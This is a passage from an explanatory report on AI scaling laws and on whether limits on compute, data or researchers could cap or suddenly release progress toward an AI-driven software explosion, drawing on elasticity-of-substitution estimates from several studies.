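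It also relies on the law far outside the range of the models behind it, and in very unbalanced cases the law is least accurate. Because the law adds two separate terms, it implies that going from 300 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.057 whether the model has 70 billion parameters or 280 billion. (The two inputs can still be complements, since σ describes trade-offs at a constant loss and not the size of a drop in loss.) Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this implication on two sets of training runs, one of 404 and one of 134. They found that more text helps a large model more than a small one, and proposed

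L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. On Videau and colleagues' main data, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new form cut the error in predicting runs outside the fitted range by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most of their tests. The exponent k doesn't change which combinations of size and data give equal loss, so σ still depends only on α and β. It is 0.72 to 0.76 for one of their two full sets of runs and 0.58 to 0.61 for the other, so size and data may be somewhat stronger complements than the Chinchilla constants suggest. On the original Chinchilla measurements, however, they found a k much closer to 1, and the new form did no better than the old. More generally, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

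### Gopher and Chinchilla

Before 2022, developers split their compute between model size and training text using a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues then found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each.

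Hoffmann and colleagues traced the mistake partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had measured short training runs. Developers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments to a model's parameters during training, and the model performs best if this reduction ends when its training text does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, designed for 130 billion tokens, for every model and recorded the loss along the way. A model stopped halfway through a schedule does worse than one trained on the same amount of text with a schedule that ends there, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Most of their models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Later researchers blamed other details too, including how the study counted parameters.

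Developers followed the rule and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens. The table uses the corrected Chinchilla law to estimate what they lost by doing this. Its figures are predictions, not measurements, because the companies used different texts and tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
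| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.040 | 0.137 | 1.995 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

For DeepMind's own model, Gopher, 1 percent more text would have lowered the loss 2.8 times as much as 1 percent more parameters, for the same added compute. Text was the binding constraint on the model even though it was not scarce. Gopher's developers had more text in their collection but, following the rule, left it unused.

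Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, drawn from the same collection. It beat Gopher on nearly every test. (Scores are percentages of correct answers.)

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
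| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | 29.5 | 43.6 |
| Natural Questions, factual recall | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| LAMBADA, the last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.2 | 80.8 |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than the larger Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. It also took less compute to run. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Chinchilla's developers also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the way of cutting text into tokens, and the mix of sources. It also covers only one pair of models, and the developers had no other comparable runs at that scale.

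Under the corrected law, a run that divided its compute well between model size and data could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. The better rule was therefore equivalent to doubling compute, or six months of progress at 4.1-fold growth a year. With the law's original constants, the gain would be roughly a tripling. MMLU scores give a longer estimate. Forecasters surveyed in 2021 had expected the best score to rise from 57.1 percent in June 2022 to 63.4 percent in June 2023, and at that pace Chinchilla's lead of 7.6 points over Gopher equals about 14 months of progress.

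In this case the slack was real, and developers could redirect it at once because they needed only a better rule, not new chips or text. The gain was still modest because size and data are only moderate complements, so Gopher's surplus parameters helped somewhat. If a model needed exactly 20 tokens per parameter, Gopher's 300 billion tokens could have supported only 15 billion parameters, and a model of that size would have matched Gopher with about a nineteenth of its compute.

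A lopsided mix of data and parameters can be deliberate. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than that because small models cost less to run. These models have too much text and too few parameters for the most efficient training, but correcting the ratio would make them more expensive to use.

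### Compute and algorithms as a product

The usual measure, effective compute, cannot represent a bottleneck between algorithms and compute. It is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory with a tenth of the chips can catch up by having algorithms ten times as efficient. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which idle chips do not increase the proportional gain from a new algorithm.

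Most measurements of algorithmic progress assume this form. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, expresses each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". If an improvement halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, its gain is 2. From hundreds of historical models, Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, a doubling every eight months. They attributed a 7.2-fold gain (with a range of 3.3 to 45.7) to the transformer, the 2017 design used in nearly all current language models.

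### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They first took a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold advantage over the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design, but all the changes together actually gave a 7.9-fold advantage.

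The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see how the advantage changed with scale. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law in compute to the remaining loss.

| Design | Exponent on compute |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | −0.093 |
| Transformer without four later improvements | −0.089 |
| LSTM | −0.067 |

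The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the later improvements help about equally at every scale. The LSTM has a different exponent, so its disadvantage grows with compute. In the experiments, it needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2017, the gap is about 77-fold.

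For the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. It has three parts:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with a transformer whose compute follows Kaplan's rule;
- 3.7-fold from replacing Kaplan's rule with Chinchilla's;
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted.

The first two depend on scale and together make up 88 percent of the total, measured logarithmically. For someone training with only 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to a 20-fold improvement.

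If an algorithm's benefit grows with compute, effective compute is no longer a simple product, and algorithms and compute are complements again. Under the fitted exponents, raising a transformer's compute tenfold improves it as much as raising an LSTM's compute about 24-fold (10 to the power 0.093/0.067). Having the better design therefore makes additional chips more valuable to a developer, and vice versa. This complementarity is weaker than a Leontief bottleneck, because LSTMs in the experiments kept improving with compute, only more slowly, and the fits imply no ceiling on them short of the irreducible loss.

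This kind of complementarity gives new support to the argument that an idea causes a larger jump if it is discovered late. Based on the extrapolated figures, the transformer improved efficiency about 77-fold when it appeared in 2017, and would have improved it several hundredfold at once if nobody had thought of it until 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that triples efficiency today but might improve it a hundredfold if it were discovered later, when developers had more compute.

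The delay has to last, however, and growing compute makes that less likely. Forethought argues that at the scale of 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. Before compute reaches that scale, an important idea may look like a minor improvement in a small experiment, or even a step backwards, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. A shortage of compute can thus hide good ideas as well as reduce their value, and when it ends, developers may find several at about the same time. Experiments at today's scale cannot show whether such ideas exist.

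These estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. By the 6ND rule, the largest training run in the study used about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the estimates for 2023 extend the fitted lines by a factor of more than 60,000. When the authors varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent up or down, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Careful tuning of LSTMs at larger sizes might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years finding the best settings for transformers and have done much less for LSTMs. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more robust, as it held in every variation the authors tried.

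Forethought thinks the study may understate the role of scale. The study counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a fixed twofold gain. One paper that Forethought cites estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and another estimates a twentyfold gain at 10^20, but in both the gain grows with compute. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute was growing, but would have doubled only about every 13 months for someone whose compute stayed at 10^18 operations. Most of the progress at that fixed level of compute came from the transformer.

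Cunningham and colleagues report a figure that is harder to reconcile with the idea that progress at a fixed, modest scale has been slow. They estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, and they attribute this to algorithmic progress. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year. The transformer cannot explain the fall, because GPT-2 was already a transformer, but better training text might explain part of it.

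The study's main gap is text quality. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data because losses on different collections of text are hard to compare. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran such experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), which compares changes in model design from GPT-2 to the recent open model OLMo-2 with changes in open text collections over about the same years. The early collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The later ones draw on the whole Internet and use trained filters to select the text that improves models most. Better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 on what they call a naive reading of their result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may be better data. If so, part of algorithmic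 efficiency belongs to the data term, where σ is about 0.74, and a shortage of good text would hold back more of the trend than the usual accounts imply.

### From loss to capability

These results all concern loss, but people care about what a model can do, which can change by a very different amount. By the corrected law, Chinchilla's loss was only 1.3 percent below Gopher's, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.5 to 13.9 percent. Yet Chinchilla scored 14 points higher than Gopher on TruthfulQA and less than two points higher on HellaSwag. A value of σ derived from loss also applies to any ability that depends on loss alone, because measuring the output on a different scale doesn't change the trade-off between inputs. But the size of a jump in loss doesn't determine the size of the jump in ability, and σ doesn't apply if the ability depends on something loss doesn't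 measure, such as whether the text contained the relevant facts.

After training a model to predict text, developers now also use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Forethought considers this probably the largest single source of improvement in recent years, but reports that no work relates its benefit to compute as clearly as the studies of loss do. Developers have not published most of their own measurements. Experiments are hard to design because reinforcement learning comes last, after many choices about text and training, and because its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those used in training.

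There is some reason to expect strong complementarity between earlier training and reinforcement learning. If a model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to strengthen, however many times the model tries. Forethought also notes reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Below some level of ability from earlier training, extra compute for reinforcement learning may therefore add almost no capability, and a better starting model could suddenly make that compute useful.

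## Whether researchers and compute can replace each other in AI research

Scaling laws describe how text and compute turn into a model. Research into better ways to train models is a separate process, and its main inputs are labour and experimental compute. AI systems now do part of the labour. If they come to do most of it, the supply of researchers could grow a thousandfold in a short time. That would speed up research a lot if a shortage of skilled people is holding it back, but much less if research also needs experiments and there are too few chips to run them.

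A laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between experiments and AI systems that do research, and it can get more of both only through better software. Developers have started to move chips toward AI labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues have no figure for the starting share, which may have been tiny.

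### The objection from manufacturing

Sceptics of a software-driven explosion point out that machine learning researchers learn what works by running experiments. They argue that a million AI researchers could design better experiments than people do, but that once each experiment was as informative as possible, more thinking would add nothing. Later discoveries would need more experiments than earlier ones, so progress would slow down if the number of chips stayed fixed.

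The research group Epoch AI quantified this objection in a passage that Forethought quotes. Epoch AI concedes that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, so it uses the economists Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of about 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that this much complementarity would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

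Forethought is not sure how Epoch AI arrived at "tenfold", but reconstructs the argument with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 corresponds to a substitution parameter (ρ) of roughly −0.4, which limits software progress to about six times its present pace. Economic estimates of ρ reportedly run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

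The table shows how the pace would change on the way to the ceiling, with compute fixed and equal weights on labour and compute.

| ρ | Labour ×10 | Labour ×100 | Labour ×100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | ×2.4 | ×3.9 | ×5.5 | ×5.7 |
| −0.2 | ×2.8 | ×6.0 | ×20 | ×32 |
| −0.1 | ×3.0 | ×7.7 | ×66 | ×1,024 |
| 0 | ×3.2 | ×10 | ×316 | no limit |

If research labour rises tenfold, the choice of the substitution parameter ρ makes little difference. Progress would be 2.4 times as fast with the value of ρ estimated from manufacturing, and 3.2 times as fast with no ceiling. The disagreement is about what happens after AI has multiplied research labour by a hundred or more.

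### Whether AI research resembles manufacturing

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research than in factories. One is that nobody has tested the CES function over the range that matters for an explosion. This is a good reason to distrust the 0.7 figure, but the true value could be lower as well as higher.

Forethought offers a thought experiment to show that labour can replace compute in principle. With unlimited AI researchers, some could work through the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so running it would need no chips. But the AI researchers would themselves run on chips, and their thinking would surely take far more computation than the experiment. The example is therefore little evidence on whether labour can replace compute in a laboratory whose total compute is fixed.

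The economic estimates also compare workplaces with different numbers of workers, so they don't measure the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Forethought cites a survey by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. If the respondents assumed unchanged compute, that improvement alone would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 in the table's first row. Eight guesses about a hypothetical laboratory are weak evidence, but they suggest that people in the field don't think their work is as constrained as a factory's.

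Forethought judges a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Abundant researchers could test ideas on smaller models, stop failing experiments early, and optimise every layer of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing ideas on smaller models. Forethought's view implies that laboratories now learn less than a tenth of what they could from their compute. That may well be true, but the claim rests on conversations and reflection, and Forethought grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

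The remaining reply is that developers can choose, from several research routes to better AI, the one that makes the best use of cheap labour. An experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, suggests a difficulty with this. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent increase in speed. The agents' budget covered experiments as well as reasoning, so a shortage of chips doesn't seem to explain the plateau. The agents probably ran out of the kind of idea they could find. However, their progress curve comes from a single run, and better models may find more improvements.

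Taking all its replies together, Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software explosion, meaning that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

### Cheaper experiments

Forethought also argues that research needs compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In a software explosion, the number of experiments would therefore grow along with labour, whereas the objection assumes that one essential input stays fixed.

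A model of AI research shows how much depends on this. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which algorithmic efficiency A improves as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ.

F is a CES function of research compute K and research labour L, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder than the last.

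Suppose that AI systems can replace human researchers completely and that the number of chips is fixed. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows along with A. Whether growth then becomes explosive depends on σ. (In the middle row, γ is the weight on compute.)

| σ between compute and labour | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 |
| equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
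| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, and growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So in this model, a σ below 1 nearly rules out a software explosion.

The conclusion changes if better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. Research compute then counts as A·K. When AI systems do nearly all the research on N chips, research labour is proportional to A·N. Because F has constant returns to scale,

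F(A·K, A·N) = A · F(K, N),

and dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ + λ). Growth explodes if φ + λ > 1, whatever σ is. Complements hold each other back only when one falls behind, and here the two inputs grow together. (If software makes AI researchers cheaper faster than it makes experiments cheaper, experiments do fall behind and σ matters again.)

A sceptic can answer that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, not just small ones. If each experiment uses 1 percent of a laboratory's compute, for example, the laboratory can never run more than a hundred at a time. On this view, better algorithms don't raise this limit, because they improve the largest models and the experiments by the same factor, and the experiments must stay close in size to the largest runs.

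Forethought has two answers to this. Researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. And if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed, because the world has enough compute for fewer of them than it did ten years ago. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect support the claim that this number has fallen. The compute of training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized runs possible on all the world's chips falls by between a fifth and a third each year.

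The historical argument is persuasive against the claim that near-frontier experiments have always been the binding constraint. It is weaker against the claim that they are about to become one, since there may have been enough experiments ten years ago that their number could fall without slowing progress. A large part of past algorithmic progress also came from changes that help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. If training compute stopped growing, progress from such changes might stop too.

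Cunningham and colleagues suggest why it might not. Perhaps researchers found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected larger runs every year. If compute stopped growing, they or the AI systems doing the work would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university groups with few chips already do to some extent. A laboratory could also stop enlarging its best model for a while, so that experiments using less compute would catch up with the frontier.

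### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Their method uses the relation between relative prices and the mix of inputs that follows from cost minimisation. In logarithms,

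ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute. Each laboratory gets its own constant, so only changes within a laboratory count. The slope of the fitted line is the estimate of σ.

The slope was 2.58, meaning that when labour became twice as expensive relative to compute, laboratories used about six times as much compute per employee. By this estimate, researchers and compute would be strong substitutes.

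Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the sceptic's point about frontier experiments. They replaced research compute K with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for, E = x · K/T, where T is the laboratory's training compute. The factor x is the gain from working at a smaller scale. If experiments a thousandth the size of the frontier run are equally informative, x is 1,000. One such experiment costs r · T/x. Putting E and its price into the first equation and rearranging gives

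ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant.

The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value when the two inputs must be used in fixed proportions. On this version, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would achieve nothing.

The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose that wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the frontier training run uses a thousand times as much compute. A frontier-sized experiment then costs a hundred times as much. Suppose also that the laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If the input is measured in units of compute, the laboratory is spending a larger share on something that became cheaper, which is how firms treat substitutes. If the input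 is measured in experiments, the same spending goes to something that became more expensive, which is how firms treat complements.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
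| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the estimates for raw compute are less consistent than that. With different compute prices, the estimate is 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies that researchers and compute are complements. From 2020 onward, it is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be 1 or less. The estimates for frontier experiments never come near 1, but this is partly because of how they constructed the data.

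### The assumed ratio of research to training compute

No laboratory publishes its research compute year by year, so Whitfill and Wu applied one ratio to every laboratory in every year. The ratio comes from a press report that OpenAI spent $1 on research compute for every $3 on training compute in 2024. They call this a significant limitation and say it could make the frontier estimate "badly wrong".

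If K is always a third of T, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't be used to estimate how laboratories adjust it when prices change. The left side of the second equation becomes ln T − ln H − ln 3, and ln T also appears on the right, so only headcount is left to determine σ. An estimate near zero then means that laboratories with a given amount of training compute didn't employ fewer people when wages were high relative to the price of compute. That is useful to know, but it falls well short of measuring how researchers and experiments combine.

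Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute (T) to the regression should not have changed σ. Adding it changed σ a great deal, which would favour the version with frontier experiments. But with data built this way, adding T would probably have changed the estimate anyway, because T is already part of the dependent variable.

The assumed ratio of research to training compute, 1 to 3, is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90 percent of its research and development compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs, a ratio of 9 to 1. Much of the gap probably comes from what each source counts as training. A wrong ratio would bias the estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade, because in logarithms a constant error only shifts the constant term. If research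 compute had grown relative to training compute in exact proportion to w/r, both estimates would be too low by 1, and the true figures would be 3.58 and 0.90.

The study leaves σ for AI research almost as uncertain as before, but it does show that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive for the same reason.

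### How much of research is compute

The weight on compute also matters, and for a moderate increase in labour it can matter more than σ. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) made an early attempt to measure it in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. They gathered the compute costs and performance of 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated the skill of each model's researchers from their publication records. They concluded from how performance depended on compute and researcher skill that a competitive research sector using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering, where equipment and software made up around 6 percent of spending in 2020.

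Developing language models seems to require even more compute relative to labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest is mostly compute and the function is Cobb-Douglas, a thousandfold increase in research labour multiplies research output by only 10 (the cube root of 1,000), compared with about 32 if labour and compute had equal weights. With these cost shares, labour would not be the tightest constraint even before AI made it abundant, so relieving it would increase output less.

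The weight also enters the condition for an explosion. When σ is 1, the condition in the table amounts to

(1 − γ) · λ/(1 − φ) > 1.

The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. One published estimate for language models, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), is 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. If research needs only labour, 1.89 is well above the threshold of 1 for a software explosion. If labour has a weight of one third, the estimate falls to 0.63, and only the top of the range still exceeds 1. A software explosion can therefore fail without any hard ceiling if research depends much more on compute than on labour.

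### Experiments that would measure σ

Better data could come from deliberate experiments, which Ho and Whitfill have called for. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that would address σ directly. A laboratory would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare how much each team achieved. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

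The survey would probably not settle much, because doubling one input has much the same effect whether or not there is a ceiling. The version with AI labour looks far more promising, because a laboratory can't hire a hundred times as many people for one team but can give it a hundred times as many AI agents while keeping its compute for experiments fixed. By the first table above, output would then rise about fourfold if ρ is −0.4 and tenfold if it is 0. A trial with a moderate number of teams might detect that difference. The agents would have to be good enough to stand in for researchers, or the trial would measure the effect of their weaknesses rather than of limited compute.

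The dispute over near-frontier experiments needs a different test, in which researchers develop improvements on small models, apply all of them to much larger ones, and record how many still help. But a test at the frontier costs as much as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could carry it out.

### Better AI labour and more of it

All these models measure research labour as a single quantity, in which enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer-science students equals Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model divides research into many tasks that complement each other. AI can do a share α of them, and people have to do the rest. AI can then improve in capability, which is the share α, or in efficiency, which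 is how much AI labour each chip supplies on the tasks AI can already do.

Each kind of progress stalls without the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold everything back. With L human researchers and unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. When AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about six times what the people could achieve alone, and at 90 percent it is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the limit rises, but the same chips have to cover more tasks and there is no additional AI labour to approach it with.

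A self-sustaining explosion therefore needs both returns to exceed 1, and the smaller return determines its speed. To estimate each return, Tadepalli compares growth in that area with growth in research staff, which is about 2.4-fold a year. He pools several estimates and finds that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07.

He measures capability with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he infers that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

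Tadepalli finds that both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated cases that allow for uncertainty in all the inputs. He warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of cases. Efficiency is also the input for which estimates vary most. One estimate he uses is a gain of more than threefold a year, while another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, is about 9 percent a year.

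Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out experimental compute. It addresses whether AI labour can replace human labour, and assumes that research can use the resulting labour. If experiments are also an essential input to research, an explosion is less likely than his simulations suggest.

### How much better models would have to speed up research

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) take a route that doesn't require knowing σ. They ask how much research effort rises when models become slightly more capable. The answer already reflects whatever shortage of compute there is, because a laboratory short of chips would gain little from a better model. Progress accelerates without more chips or staff if

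(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index has risen about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one unit of natural logarithm), and they assume that a 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Each additional point on the index must then raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

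For comparison, they look at models from a single company, Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

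Even 9 percent per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and an engineer who works four times as fast doesn't make research four times as productive when research also depends heavily on compute. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point over 16 points.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold, which covers everything developers do and not only the first stage of training. If research inputs still triple each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent from Anthropic's survey. But laboratories have recently been putting far more compute into AI labour, so research inputs may be growing faster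 than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. The latest points on the index are also probably worth more than the 16-point average, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

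## Whether developers keep inputs in balance, so that slack never builds up

A sudden gain requires slack, which costs money. A laboratory with too little text for its chips is paying for chips that add almost nothing to its models. It would do better to buy fewer chips and more text, and it can keep shifting money until an extra dollar brings the same improvement whichever input it buys. If developers behave this way, a shortage of one input never leaves a large stock of the others unused, and ending the shortage improves capabilities very little.

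### Why imbalance is expensive

The argument for jumps depends on inputs being strong complements, but this also gives developers more reason to keep them in balance. Suppose two inputs cost the same and an even split of the budget is best. A laboratory that spends three quarters of its budget on one of them loses half its output under fixed proportions, a quarter if the substitution parameter ρ is −1, 13 percent under Cobb-Douglas, and nothing if the inputs are perfect substitutes. A developer therefore loses more by letting an overhang form when that overhang would be worth more.

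A developer can also act before a shortage begins. If it expects to run out of useful text in two years, it can order fewer chips today, buy access to archives, and ask its researchers to look for methods that need less text.

Chips are easy to keep busy because the same chip can do several jobs. In its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic described its compute as one resource shared by all its work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that, of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use, at most 27 percent to serving paying customers, and about 7 percent to free access. If Anthropic had stopped serving all users, paying and free, and moved that compute to research and training, it would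 have had only about 50 percent more for that work.

Developers also have reason to fear buying too much compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that an oversized order could bankrupt Anthropic if demand fell short, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signalled he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk. A source quoted in the article says the company schedules training around peak hours to save money.

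Income from AI can also fund more of whichever input is scarce. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of AI progress, AI raises economic output, and the extra income finances more compute and data collection, which can ease a bottleneck before it becomes severe.

### Invention aimed at the scarce input

If developers cannot buy more of the scarce input, they can try to invent ways of using less of it. The economist John Hicks suggested in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes relatively expensive, people have more reason to invent methods that economise on it. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs, so a dollar saved on machines is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages.

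Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) shows when Hicks's idea holds. An invention that makes a scarce input more productive is valuable because what that input produces sells at a high price, while an invention that improves a plentiful input is valuable because there is more of the input to use it with. The first effect is stronger when the inputs are complements, so inventors focus on the scarce input, and the second is stronger when they are substitutes.

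The CES function shows why σ decides the matter. Let a and b be the efficiency with which a developer uses two inputs, x and z:

Y = (½(a·x)^ρ + ½(b·z)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

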